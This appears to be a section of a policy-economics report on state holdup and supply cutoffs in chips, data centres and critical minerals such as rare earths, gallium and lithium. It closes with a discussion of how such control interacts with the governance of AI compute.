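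On 11 November the Amsterdam court allowed the officials it had put in charge to look for new investors and ordered Wingtech not to interfere. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech could face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the officials had proposed leaving it with the Chinese business and a minority of the rest, which it called "expropriation". The officials deny trying to expropriate anyone and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake. If they sell control to others, the amount Wingtech receives will be the best evidence of who is right. Nexperia's interim chief executive still thought the two halves could reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

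Nexperia's chips are simple compared with AI processors, but its Chinese unit still needed most of a year to find replacement wafers. A state that seized half of an advanced chipmaker would wait far longer, because there might be no other company that could supply what the other half had made.

### American demands on Nvidia and Intel

The United States has taken value from chip companies without seizing anything, by charging for permission to export and by attaching new conditions to money it had already promised.

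Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on sales to China. The American government lifted its 2025 ban on the chip after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in December 2026 that when the company wanted to sell the stronger H200, President Trump asked for 50%, Huang offered 15% and they settled on 25% (Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

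The H20 deal looks like holdup of an investor. Nvidia had spent money on a chip designed mainly to meet US export rules for China, and the US government then changed the rules and asked for a share of the revenue. The H200 is different because Nvidia had developed it for customers everywhere. It could have kept selling the chip outside China, and Huang described access to the Chinese market as "a big gift". Neither payment would be an expropriation in Duncan's sense, since Nvidia never had a contract guaranteeing it the right to export.

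The state's income from such a deal also depends on sales it doesn't control. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter of 2026, which at 25% would have brought the government $600 million. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia stopped shipping them in November, though it still had approval, and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast.

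Intel's case is closer to Panguna's. The company had won $8.9 billion in government grants, mostly to build chip plants in the United States. In August 2025 the government said it wanted about 10% of Intel's shares before it would pay out the money. Fortune (2025) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CNBC the money "was already committed under the Biden administration". Trump later said the country had paid nothing for the shares, which he valued at about $11 billion.

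Court documents cited in Stan (2026), *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, show that a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the mistake of thinking this was a negotiation, and said that a refusal would have consequences he could not predict. Intel's board minutes described the terms as unattractive, but the directors approved them two days later. Stan also reports that Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A shareholder who accuses the board of giving in to "extortion" will have a hearing on 10 December 2026.

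How much Intel lost depends on what it would have received otherwise. If all the money would have arrived on time, Intel gave away $11 billion of shares for nothing. If Intel would have had to wait years and meet conditions for some of it, getting the money early was worth something. Either way, the government changed the terms after Intel had begun spending on the plants. Intel couldn't move them, and it needed the same government's goodwill for later orders and permits. The government took no board seat, so the engineers stayed under the company's management and the state avoided the main drawback of nationalization.

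Alami and Riofrancos (2026) argue in *Trumpian State Capitalism* that the United States is a late adopter of methods that many other governments were already using. State-owned enterprises around the world hold about $54 trillion in assets, up from $13 trillion in 2000. Their argument and Duncan's figures for Australia and Canada both suggest that such methods are not limited to poor or unstable states.

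### Taiwan's rules on where TSMC builds

Taiwan is both the host state of the world's most advanced chip plants and the home state of TSMC, which owns them, so it has little reason to seize them. It worries instead that TSMC will move its most advanced work abroad, and it limits what the company may build elsewhere. For years officials required overseas plants to use a process at least one generation behind the newest one in Taiwan, and in late 2025 they described a stricter rule of two generations.

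The United States has pushed to move some advanced chipmaking from Taiwan to its own soil. TSMC said in March 2025 that it would raise its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. That September Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed that the United States should make half of the advanced chips it needs and Taiwan the other half. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that her government would not agree to such a split. In January 2026 the two sides signed a trade deal in which Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs.

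Taiwan's rule partly protects TSMC from the American government. Once the company has spent $165 billion in Arizona, Washington could demand shares or lower prices, much as it did with Intel. But if the newest processes and the engineers who develop them stay in Taiwan, an Arizona plant without TSMC would soon fall behind, which keeps e low. But the rule also keeps TSMC's customers dependent on an island that China claims. Taiwan's government may see that dependence as an advantage, since it gives other countries a reason to defend Taiwan.

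In September 2025 Taiwan tried to put pressure on South Africa by announcing restrictions on chip exports to it. South Africa had been trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the restrictions within days, after South Africa asked for talks. The episode is weak evidence about Taiwan's power, because it ended quickly and South Africa buys few chips, but it does show that a state can threaten to withhold chips for reasons unrelated to money.

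### Data centres in the Gulf

Gulf governments ask foreign technology companies for things similar to what mineral-rich states such as Congo or Zimbabwe might ask of mining companies. Since 2024, foreign companies have generally needed a regional headquarters in Saudi Arabia to win government contracts there. Yew and colleagues describe an agreement under which Nvidia trains Saudi government and university scientists to develop and run AI models.

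Saudi Arabia has also offered to give up some of its power over data. A draft law published in 2025 would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under another country's laws. That could reassure customers who fear that Saudi officials will demand their files. It would do less to reassure the data centre's owner, who would still depend on Saudi land and electricity.

The Gulf differs from a mining country most in ownership. G42, a local company, is building the large AI campus planned in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and other American companies are to use. In May 2025 the Emirates also agreed to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones it gets at home. Unlike the host of a mine, which gives a foreigner permission to invest, the host here sinks much of the money itself, in buildings and power stations, and needs the American government's permission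 because the chips require export licences.

The host can therefore be the victim of holdup. A data centre is worth little without chips, so after a Gulf state has paid for one, the American government could ask for more investment, or for a promise to avoid Chinese equipment, before approving the next shipment of chips. The American chip rule of November 2026 suggests how this could happen, because it covers countries such as Malaysia that had already attracted many data centres.

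The Gulf states can bargain with cheap energy and plenty of capital at a time when American companies are short of power and places to build. But their bargaining position is strongest before construction starts, when a mining country's is weakest.

### Is AI like oil?

Yew and colleagues argue that companies selling "sovereign AI" to governments are in much the same position as oil companies in the Middle East before nationalization. Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. They compare Nvidia's talk of partnership with that of Aramco, which was then American-owned and hired historians and political scientists to present its work as helping to build the Saudi nation. They also compare cloud services with European names to the Iraq Petroleum Company, whose main connection to Iraq was the location of its oil.

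After states took over, they still depended on foreign expertise, which Yew and colleagues attribute partly to how the companies had trained local people. Workers learned to operate particular machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. A country whose programmers have learned only Nvidia's tools might be similarly dependent even if it owned a data centre outright. This fits Çakır Melek's finding that oil output per worker fell after nationalization, and it suggests that a host which wants a higher e should ask companies to train local engineers before it asks for shares.

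They also describe how the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, used complicated royalty formulas to settle disputes with Iran while keeping control of the business. Even when newer contracts gave states more formal authority, officials often couldn't examine the company's operations well enough to use that authority. A government that hosts a foreign data centre could have a similar problem, since inspecting the building would reveal little about what the chips were computing.

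Their evidence on Nvidia comes from blog posts that the company labelled "sovereign" between 2019 and December 2025. These posts are good evidence of how Nvidia sells its products, but not of what governments signed. A government that repeats the company's slogans in public may still have bargained hard in private.

The comparison with oil fails most clearly over the resource itself. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that oil companies came to buy something already in the ground, while AI companies offer to develop something that any country can supposedly have. They understate the economic consequence. A country can tax an oilfield's resource rent without driving the company away, but most data-centre sites earn very little such rent. If a country demands a large share, the next data centre will probably be built in a neighbouring country.

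Huang has said that countries should not export their data for others to refine into AI and sell back to them, which is almost Indonesia's argument about nickel ore. But a country still has its data after exporting it, which is not true of ore. A ban on data exports may protect privacy or attract a data centre, but it cannot create scarcity as a ban on ore exports can, unless the data is both valuable and impossible to get elsewhere.

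Data centres also lose their value faster than oilfields. A state that nationalized an oilfield in the 1970s could sell its oil for decades, and the oil did not become obsolete while the state learned to run the wells. A state that takes a data centre has perhaps five years before it needs new chips from the companies it offended, or from their rivals. Oil states faced a similar problem with buyers, who could embargo their oil, until so many states nationalized in the 1970s that an embargo could no longer work. The equivalent change for data centres would be a second source of advanced chips, large enough to supply any host state that the first had cut off.

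## What protects investors and buyers from holdup?

A second source of advanced chips would make data centres more tempting to seize, because the host could keep more of what they earn. A state seizes a project when (e − t) × V > L, so investors can make seizure less likely by raising the share t that the state gets under the deal, lowering the fraction e that it could keep on its own, or raising the penalty L for breaking the deal. They can also invest in stages, so that less of V is at risk at once.

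A state gains from cutting off buyers if p × C > S + F. Buyers are therefore safer if a cutoff is less likely to win the state a concession, if the concession is worth less, or if the state would lose more customers.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-linked taxes | Raise t in booms | Companies can understate their profits |
| State shareholding | Raises t once the shares pay dividends | Debt can delay dividends for many years |
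| Arbitration | Raises L, sometimes lowers e | Slow, and winners struggle to collect |
| Stockpiles | Lower p | Buyers must fill them before a cutoff |
| Price floors | Raise F by keeping rival suppliers open | Taxpayers carry the price risk |
| Substitutes and recycling | Lower C, raise F | Weak for magnets |
| Owning the mine | Removes the seller's power over the buyer | The host state can still hold up the owner |

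### Taxes that rise with profits

In the worked example, a state that could keep 70% of the surplus on its own broke its 40% deal at V = 4,000, because the gain of 1,200 exceeded the 900 it would lose. If the contract had raised the state's share to 50% at that point, the gain from breaking it would have been (0.7 − 0.5) × 4,000 = 800, less than the 900 it would lose, and the state would have kept the deal.

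By the same arithmetic, the state keeps the deal as long as its share is at least e − L/V, so the tax scale has to raise that share as the mine becomes more valuable.

| V ($ million) | Lowest safe share for the state | Most the company can keep ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 25% | 1,500 |
| 4,000 | 47.5% | 2,100 |
| 8,000 | 58.75% | 3,300 |

The company still earns more in a boom, but it can safely keep only 30 cents of each extra dollar. By contrast, the export taxes in the early mining contracts that Duncan describes left most of a windfall with the investor.

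Lukyanov and Ly (2026), in *Taxing Capital to Protect It*, develop a related idea for taxes in general. In their model, a budget authority must raise a fixed sum from taxes on wages and on the return on capital. A ruler may then seize part of what investors have left. Some rulers never do this, while opportunists hold back only when a good reputation is worth more to them than what they could seize. If the authority taxes capital more and wages less, there is less to seize, and opportunists hold back more often. The proof covers cases where the opportunist is wavering between the two choices and the wage tax is below the rate that would raise the most revenue.

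Investors can come out ahead even if they pay more tax. Suppose a project returns 100, the tax is 20%, and there is a 30% chance that the ruler takes everything else. The investor's expected return is 56. With a 40% tax, the investor does better only if the chance of seizure falls below about 7%. A higher tax therefore has to reduce the risk of seizure a lot, and Lukyanov and Ly find that investment rises only under a further condition. When opportunistic rulers behave well more often, good behaviour is weaker evidence of honesty, so it improves their reputation less.

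Their result also assumes that the ruler cannot take the tax revenue. A military government that controls the treasury could take the money either way. This matters less in the seizure condition, where the state wants the tax revenue for itself and a higher t gives it more.

Profit-linked taxes have practical drawbacks too. They bring in little during a slump, when a government may badly need money. Officials can weigh copper at the port more easily than they can check a company's accounts, and a company can shrink its taxable profit by paying high fees or interest to its parent company. These drawbacks are a good reason to combine a small royalty with a tax on profits.

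### What arbitration has paid

A contract can also include a stabilisation clause, which promises that the tax rules will not change. The new agreement for Niger's Madaouela project contains one. Such a clause can backfire if it freezes the state's share at, say, 40%, because the state is more tempted to break it as the price rises. Freezing a sliding scale instead lets the share rise with V. A stabilisation clause can't stop a legislature from passing a new law, so its main value is in making a breach easier to prove.

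Investment treaties and many mining contracts let a foreign company take its claim against the host state to arbitration, often at the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). The company can take a decade to win and longer to collect the award.

| Company and state | Loss | Award or settlement | What the company got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occidental, Ecuador (oil) | 2006 | $1.8 billion in 2012, cut to about $1.1 billion in 2015 | About $1 billion, from 2016 |
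| ConocoPhillips, Venezuela (oil) | 2007 | About $8.7 billion in 2019 | Most still unpaid in early 2025 |
| Tethyan, Pakistan (copper) | 2011 | $5.8 billion in 2019 | A new deal in 2022 |
| Repsol, Argentina (oil) | 2012 | Settled in 2014 | $5 billion in bonds |
| GoviEx, Niger (uranium) | 2024 | Settled in 2026 | The project back, with a smaller share |

Tethyan, a joint venture of Barrick and the Chilean company Antofagasta, had spent about $220 million exploring the Reko Diq deposit when Pakistan refused it a mining lease. The tribunal valued the unbuilt mine at $4.1 billion. With interest, the award was nearly as much as the International Monetary Fund had agreed to lend Pakistan that same month, so full payment was never likely. The companies used the award as a bargaining tool instead. Barrick took half of a revived project, and Antofagasta left with $900 million.

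A distant award does little to deter a government from seizing a mine. Suppose ministers expect a $1,000 million award in twelve years, think there is an even chance of having to pay it, and discount the future at 10% a year. Leaving out interest on the award, the threat adds about $160 million to L, but in the worked example L would have to rise by 300 to prevent the seizure. The ministers may also expect to be out of office by the time of the award.

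GoviEx filed its case in December 2024, and both sides suspended it a month later to negotiate. *Niger Doubles Its Stake in a Big Uranium Project to 40%* (Diarra, 2026) reports that the settlement doubled the state's holding. GoviEx got its project back in under two years, which is fast, but in exchange its share fell from 80% to 60%.

### What Orano's ruling achieved

Orano's main success against Niger is the tribunal's interim order of September 2025, which told Niger not to sell or transfer the uranium from the seized mine. The order worked much faster than an award could have, because it lowered e. Hessoun reports that in May 2026 Niger's mining minister complained of what was nearly "judicial harassment" and admitted that the cases were blocking sales. A convoy that left for the coast of Togo in November 2025 had got no further than Niamey.

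The order has not restored anything to Orano. According to World Nuclear News, Niger cancelled the company's concession at Arlit in May 2026 and then gave the permit to a state company. Orano's representative in the country had been detained for four months when the tribunal ruled, according to Orano's *The ICSID Arbitral Tribunal Opposes the Sale by the State of Niger*. In February 2026 Niger's ruler, General Tiani, offered to return about 95 tonnes as Orano's share of the uranium, but 63.4% of the whole stock would be more than 1,100 tonnes. The offer led to no agreement.

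This kind of order probably works unusually well for uranium, because few companies buy it, governments track it closely, and the buyers have assets that a court could reach. Mali could have sold Barrick's gold much more easily. A tribunal might also struggle to enforce such an order over a seized data centre, because its output leaves over a network and there is no cargo to trace.

Buyers have much less legal protection. Their governments can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), as the United States, the European Union and Japan did in 2012 over China's rare-earth quotas. They won, and China dropped the quotas in 2015, but prices had already collapsed by then. The EU also won a case against Indonesia's nickel ore ban in 2022. Indonesia kept the ban and appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which has lacked a quorum since 2019.

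### Shared ownership at Oyu Tolgoi

Giving the state shares in the mine is another way to raise t. Suppose the state in the worked example takes 40% of the surplus in tax and also owns 34% of the company. It then gets 34% of the remaining 60%, which brings its total to about 60% of the surplus. Seizing the mine at V = 4,000 would gain the state only 384. Even if the state paid nothing for its shares, the company would expect to earn 1,188 from a mine that costs 1,000 to build.

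Mongolia has a 34% stake in Oyu Tolgoi, a very large copper and gold mine in the Gobi Desert. Rio Tinto, the Anglo-Australian company that runs the mine, holds the other 66%. Turquoise Hill, a Canadian company that Rio Tinto controlled, lent the state the money for its share of the construction costs and charged interest. The state was supposed to repay the debt from its dividends. By the start of 2022 it owed $2.4 billion, of which $1.4 billion was the original investment and the rest was interest, according to dailypost.mn.

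By June 2026, the state had still received no dividends to pay it with. In Sonin.mn's interview *Н.Алтанхуяг* (2026), a member of parliament who was first deputy prime minister when the two sides signed the 2009 agreement says the government had expected its first dividend by 2020. So during those years the state's real t, in the example's terms, was closer to 40% than 60%, and the shares did little to reduce its temptation.

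In January 2022 Turquoise Hill agreed to cancel the entire debt. Rio Tinto's *Oyu Tolgoi partners reach comprehensive agreement* described this as "resetting the relationship", and the mine's board, which includes the state's representatives, approved underground mining as part of the same package. More than 80% of the mine's value lay underground, according to the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which had arranged $1.2 billion of loans for the project. The owners had already sunk billions in the open pit and the shafts, so this looks a lot like holdup. But the underground mine was late and well over budget, and Mongolians could reasonably object to paying interest because of delays they hadn't caused.

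The partners changed the terms again in 2026. Shuud.mn's *Монгол Улс "Оюу толгой" төслөөс ашиг хүртэх боломж нээгдлээ* (2026), a Mongolian news report, says they cut the interest on shareholder loans to the mine from 10.5% to 7.9% and management costs by $2.2 billion. An unpaid loan of $1 billion grows to $2.7 billion in ten years at 10.5%, compared with $2.1 billion at 7.9%. Participants in a public hearing had said the interest was 3–6% higher than on typical mining loans, according to the Mongolian Mining Journal.

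Rio Tinto says the shareholders' agreement required the partners to review the rate periodically. If so, the 2026 change was made under the contract, unlike the debt cancellation. A scheduled review lets the state ask for better terms without breaking the contract, and may be the most useful feature of the arrangement.

Oyu Tolgoi's first dividends are now due in 2027, though so far this is a plan set out in a letter. The government hopes to collect 3 trillion tugrik (about $850 million) that year on top of taxes and royalties, according to МҮОНРТ's *Оюу Толгой” ХХК 2027 оноос ногдол ашиг олгоно гэдгээ захидлаар мэдэгдлээ* (2026), a notice on the public broadcaster's site.

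Oyu Tolgoi is a success in that Mongolia has never seized the mine and it has grown. By Rio Tinto's count, it has brought the country $6.1 billion in taxes, fees and other payments since 2010. Little of this is evidence for shared ownership, because the state's shares had paid no dividends. The stake also didn't persuade everyone that the mine was partly theirs. S&P Global reported that in June 2026 protesters blocked the road to China for two days to stop the export of what they called "Oyu Tolgoi's wealth". A plain tax on profits would have given the state money sooner and been easier to explain.

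### Stockpiles and Project Vault

Buyers can make a cutoff less likely to work by storing enough material to outlast it. In February 2026 the United States announced Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals for American manufacturers. The government's Export-Import Bank agreed to lend up to $10 billion, and private investors were to add nearly $2 billion. Manufacturers that join commit to buying materials from the reserve later and pay the cost of holding them until then. At 5% interest, holding $10 billion of metal would cost $500 million a year, plus storage costs.

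These markets are small: the loan exceeds the combined value of a year of China's magnet exports and a year of the world's gallium. Money is therefore not the main obstacle. The reserve has to buy from the same market as today's users, and for dysprosium, terbium and gallium that means buying mostly from China, under licences that China can refuse. The $10 billion is also a borrowing limit, so we can't infer from it how much metal is in storage.

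Some inputs are easier to stockpile than others. Helium leaks, and a magnet cut for one motor may not fit the next design. Storing the metals and alloys used in magnets makes more sense, but they help only if somebody outside China can turn them into magnets.

### Why price cuts deter new mines

A stockpile runs out, so buyers also want new suppliers. A dominant producer can discourage them without restricting anything.

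Suppose the dominant producer sells 50,000 tonnes of a metal a year at $110 a kilogram. A newcomer could sell 5,000 tonnes at a cost of $100 a kilogram, made up of $60 in running costs and $40 to repay the plant. The newcomer would profit at the current price, but if the dominant producer cut its price to $55, the newcomer would lose money on every kilogram and close. The price could then go back up. If the cut were only to $65, the plant would keep running because the price would cover its running costs, but the investors would never earn back what they spent to build it. Investors who foresee this don't build, so the dominant producer may never have to cut its price.

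The threat is less convincing than it sounds, because the dominant producer would lose $55 a kilogram on its own much larger sales, or $2.75 billion a year. If its running costs are $50 a kilogram, it would lose only $300 million a year in profit to the newcomer. A price war makes commercial sense mainly if it also scares off many other newcomers, or if a government wants to keep its power over buyers and will pay for it. Prices can also collapse because too many producers expanded at once, which is about as bad for the newcomer's lenders.

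A price floor protects against both dangers. If a government guarantees the newcomer $110 and the price falls to $55, taxpayers pay $275 million a year and the plant stays open. The dominant producer gives up $2.75 billion without removing its rival, so it has little reason to start a price war. Taxpayers also have to pay when prices are low for ordinary reasons.

The American defence department made this kind of promise to MP Materials in July 2025. It guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in magnets, for ten years. At the market price then, around $60, the guarantee would cost $65 million a year for the roughly 1,300 tonnes that MP made in 2024, and $300 million for the 6,000 tonnes it wants to make. Once a new magnet factory is running, the department is also due to receive 30% of any amount above $110, so the state's share rises when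 prices are high.

The department also bought about 15% of MP for $400 million and promised to find buyers for the new factory's entire output for ten years. The factory should bring MP's capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, about a sixth of what China exported in 2024. But it isn't due to open until 2028, so it offers no protection against a cutoff before then. The price floor has mainly kept one mine in business and made it possible to finance the next plant.

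Patient support for an alternative supplier can reduce a country's dependence on a dominant one, as it did for Japan. After the 2010 dispute, a Japanese state agency and a trading company put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian rare-earth producer, and eased its repayments when prices fell. Lynas survived the slump that bankrupted Molycorp. Over roughly a decade, Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60%, though it still bought most of its rare earths from China.

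### Allied agreements

If one country pays for a new refinery, every other buyer benefits from the extra supply, so each has a reason to let someone else pay. Allied agreements are meant to overcome this. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia.

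The declaration is not binding and does not commit any member to deliver materials. It is thus another self-enforcing agreement, and it will be tested when two members need the same metal. There is some reason to doubt that it will hold. During the magnet shortage in June 2025, India, which has since joined Pax Silica, reportedly asked its state rare-earth company to suspend a long-standing agreement to supply Japan so that Indian manufacturers could have the material.

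A shared price floor would commit its members more firmly. In February 2026 Vice President JD Vance proposed a trading zone whose members would use tariffs to keep mineral prices above a minimum. Manufacturers would then bear the cost instead of taxpayers. The extra cost would be small for chips and robots, because minerals make up so little of their price, but manufacturers outside the zone could still buy the metal for less.

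### Substitution and recycling

Substitutes reduce C, because a buyer who can redesign a product has less reason to give in. BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors use copper windings instead of permanent magnets. These motors are bulkier, which matters less in a car than in a robot's arm. A company can also prepare a second design without producing it, which takes some engineering time but may be enough to make a threat less worthwhile.

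Recycling works well for helium, which a chip plant can capture on site. Magnets can't be recycled until someone scraps the machine they are in. Old electronics, cars and hard drives could supply magnets for the first robots, but recycling alone can't meet the demand of a fast-growing industry. If robot production grew by 20% a year and robots lasted ten years, recovering every magnet from every old robot would supply just 16% of the magnets for new ones, and faster growth would lower that share. Apple agreed in 2025 to buy $500 million of magnets that MP Materials will make from recycled material, with deliveries from 2027.

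### Does owning the mine secure supply?

A buyer who doesn't trust a supplier can buy the supplier, which is the solution Klein and colleagues expected for newspaper presses. Chinese companies have done this on a large scale in lithium. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (Irizawa, 2026) finds that China refined 72% of the world's lithium in 2024 but mined only 21%. If each mine's output is divided among its owners, however, Chinese companies' share of mined lithium was 38%.

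Irizawa collected data on production, capacity, costs and ownership for lithium mines and refineries worldwide from 2015 to 2024, and used them to estimate a model of the industry. Each company in the model seeks its own profit but also gives some weight to the profits of other companies its owners hold shares in. If ore costs $3,000 to mine and sells for $8,000, a refiner that owns half the mine gets back half of the $5,000 margin. The ore effectively costs it $5,500, so it refines more. The mine may also refuse to sell to its owners' rivals, and a lithium producer may limit its output to avoid lowering the price for other companies its owners hold shares in.

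Shared ownership is associated with access to ore. Of 1,485 possible pairs of mines and refineries, only 55 had a reported supply link in 2024. Pairs with a common owner were about 60 percentage points more likely to have a link, but having Chinese owners on both sides did not make a link any more likely. For example, Greenbushes, a large Australian mine then owned by the Chinese company Tianqi and the American company Albemarle, gave priority to its owners. In 2016, a subsidiary of the Chinese refiner Yahua could not buy any ore there.

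Canada has made Chinese investors sell stakes in lithium companies, and Australia has stopped a China-linked investor from taking full ownership of one. Irizawa used the model to simulate Chinese companies selling all their overseas lithium mines and brine operations to local owners, and compared the effects with those of a ban on ore exports to China.

| Change from 2024 baseline | Chinese owners sell | Ore export ban |
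|---|---|---|
| Ore bought on the open market | +20.9% | −69.6% |
| Ore bought from affiliated mines | −47.8% | −72.0% |
| Ore price | +0.8% | +157% in China, −65% elsewhere |
| Lithium output | +0.06% | −25.4% |
| Lithium price | −0.1% | +77.2% |

The sale would move a lot of ore onto the open market and change almost nothing else. Refiners would lose their cheap ore and make slightly less lithium, while producers that extract lithium from salty underground water, which need no ore, would make slightly more. Chinese refiners could still buy from the same mines, so a government that forces out Chinese owners does not secure the ore for its own factories.

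The export ban would keep overseas ore out of Chinese refineries, but other countries could still buy the ore, so the ban would not reserve it for the producing country's own factories. Refineries outside China would soon be full, and all production outside China would replace only 41% of what China lost. Buyers use only about half a percent less lithium for each 1% rise in price, so the shortage would push the price up steeply.

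These results assume fixed capacity, so they describe the first few years, before anyone could build more refineries. The model also overstates total mine output by 17%. A more basic limitation is that it treats Chinese companies as separate profit-maximising businesses. Irizawa tests one alternative, in which they act together in refining. The same sale would then raise lithium output by 2.2%, though from a much lower starting point, and open-market ore purchases would fall. But governments worry most that Beijing might order companies to withhold ore in a crisis, and a model of profits can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

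Owning a mine protects a company against other companies much more than against the state where the mine is located. The owner no longer depends on a seller, but it cannot move the mine if the government restricts exports. Zimbabwe suspended exports of lithium concentrate in February 2026 although Chinese companies owned much of its mining, and in April it let approved producers resume under quotas.

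## How does control of materials affect the governance of compute?

Zimbabwe could stop its lithium exports because lithium is a physical good that customs officers can inspect and hold at a border. Many AI policy researchers want governments to control AI chips in a similar way. This is part of compute governance, which means monitoring or steering AI development by controlling the chips and data centres that supply its computing power, or "compute". But chip plants need refined metals, and a government that restricts chips may depend on another government for those metals.

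### Why regulators focus on chips

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the first full case for governing AI through compute. They argue that compute has four properties that data, algorithms and talent mostly lack:

- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
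- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and they know how many operations each can perform per second.
- Few firms supply it. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds.

These properties would let governments see who is training large models, steer computing power towards safer uses, and cut off developers who break the rules. They also let governments turn a limit on AI models into a limit on hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform that many operations, so the draft treaty requires governments to declare and monitor every larger cluster.

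The case has become somewhat weaker since 2024. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. It identified the buildings that house only 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years.

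Existing export controls also depend on checks that nobody can yet make reliably. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these controls assume officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale, spot resale through other countries, and stop banned users from renting the same computing power online. The US government has also begun to control models directly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person. Chips are probably still the best place to monitor large AI projects, but they will be less useful for monitoring small ones.

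### Gallium as a point of control

Gallium is much harder to detect than a data centre. The world's output in 2025, about 909 tonnes, would fit on 37 lorries carrying 25 tonnes each. Inspectors have no gallium mines to watch, and a satellite picture of an alumina plant probably wouldn't show whether it was recovering any gallium.

A country can block gallium exports at its border. According to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, American companies still had trouble getting Chinese gallium after the truce. But the seller loses control once a shipment has left, and traders can resell it, as they did with antimony. Chips, unlike raw metals, can remain under some control after they are sold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that chips are designed products, "not inert raw substances", so manufacturers could program them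 to check their location and shut down if someone moves them to a forbidden country.

Inspectors could easily weigh gallium but would learn little about computing from it, because much of it goes into other products, such as LEDs, phones and radar. Suppose AI data centres used 2% of the world's gallium, or about 18 tonnes a year. A secret project with 1% of that computing power would need about 180 kilograms, which is 0.02% of world output. To detect the project, inspectors would have to account for nearly every kilogram that LED and radar makers bought. The project could also avoid gallium by using silicon power converters.

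As a means of governing compute, gallium matches chips only in how concentrated its production is, since China produces about 99% of it. This concentration gives power to one government, itself a competitor in AI, rather than to an international regulator. It may not last, because alumina plants in other countries could recover gallium.

Other metals have the same weakness. Making a million humanoid robots a year would use only about 2% of the world's neodymium magnets, so an inspector who counted magnets would mostly be counting those in cars and other machines. Sastry and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both compare chips to uranium, which is a useful control point partly because it has few uses outside reactors and weapons. Gallium has many uses, and a developer can train an AI model with very little of it. A government can therefore restrict refined metals to put pressure on a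 whole country, but it can't track them to find out what anyone there is doing with AI.

### Retaliation

A government that restricts a rival's access to chips should expect retaliation. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that China had responded to American chip controls with controls on raw materials for chipmaking. Quartz's *There's a fragile trade war truce* also describes China's later cut in rare-earth exports as punishment for chip restrictions. Asia Times observes that China modelled its rules for foreign-made goods on the American rules for chips.

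The threat of a metals cutoff raises the expected cost of imposing a chip control. Suppose a control is worth $10 billion to the government that imposes it and costs its chipmakers $4 billion in sales, leaving a net benefit of $6 billion. If a cutoff would cost the country $30 billion, a 20% chance of one would cancel that benefit.

The United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026 despite this threat. China held off on retaliating, and The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that it was waiting to see how Washington enforced the rules. The threat may therefore affect enforcement more than the written rules. Officials worried about magnet supplies could approve more licences or investigate fewer smugglers, and outsiders would struggle to detect this.

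Retaliation also makes security rules negotiable. An opinion article in Gulf Times claims that the United States relaxed its controls on AI chips in response to China's rare-earth controls, although Nvidia's lobbying may have mattered as much. If a government will relax chip limits to get magnets, its allies have less reason to adopt the same limits, and AI developers have less reason to expect them to last.

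This problem mainly affects rules aimed at another country. A law that made American companies report their largest training runs would take nothing from China and give it little reason to retaliate. The same is true of limits that both countries have agreed to.

### Demands for a part in the agreement

A state that controls an important input can ask for a say in how any agreement on AI works. Scher and colleagues plan for this in their proposed treaty. Its council would start with the United States and China, each with a veto, and allow for other members that have "specific leverage over AI development".

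China's AI industry would give it a place in negotiations over an agreement on compute even without its metals, but the metals could get it better terms, particularly on inspections. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai criticises an American rule under which buyers of more than 1,000 chips would probably need US approval and would have to disclose the purpose of their data centre, calling this largely one-way transparency. China could offer a secure supply of metals in return for equal access to American data centres.

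A state with metals but no AI industry has less leverage over an agreement to limit AI. Withholding the metals might reduce chip production, but the agreement could survive that. The state might instead threaten to supply countries that had refused to join, but they would still need chip plants and ASML's machines, which are much harder to get than the metals.

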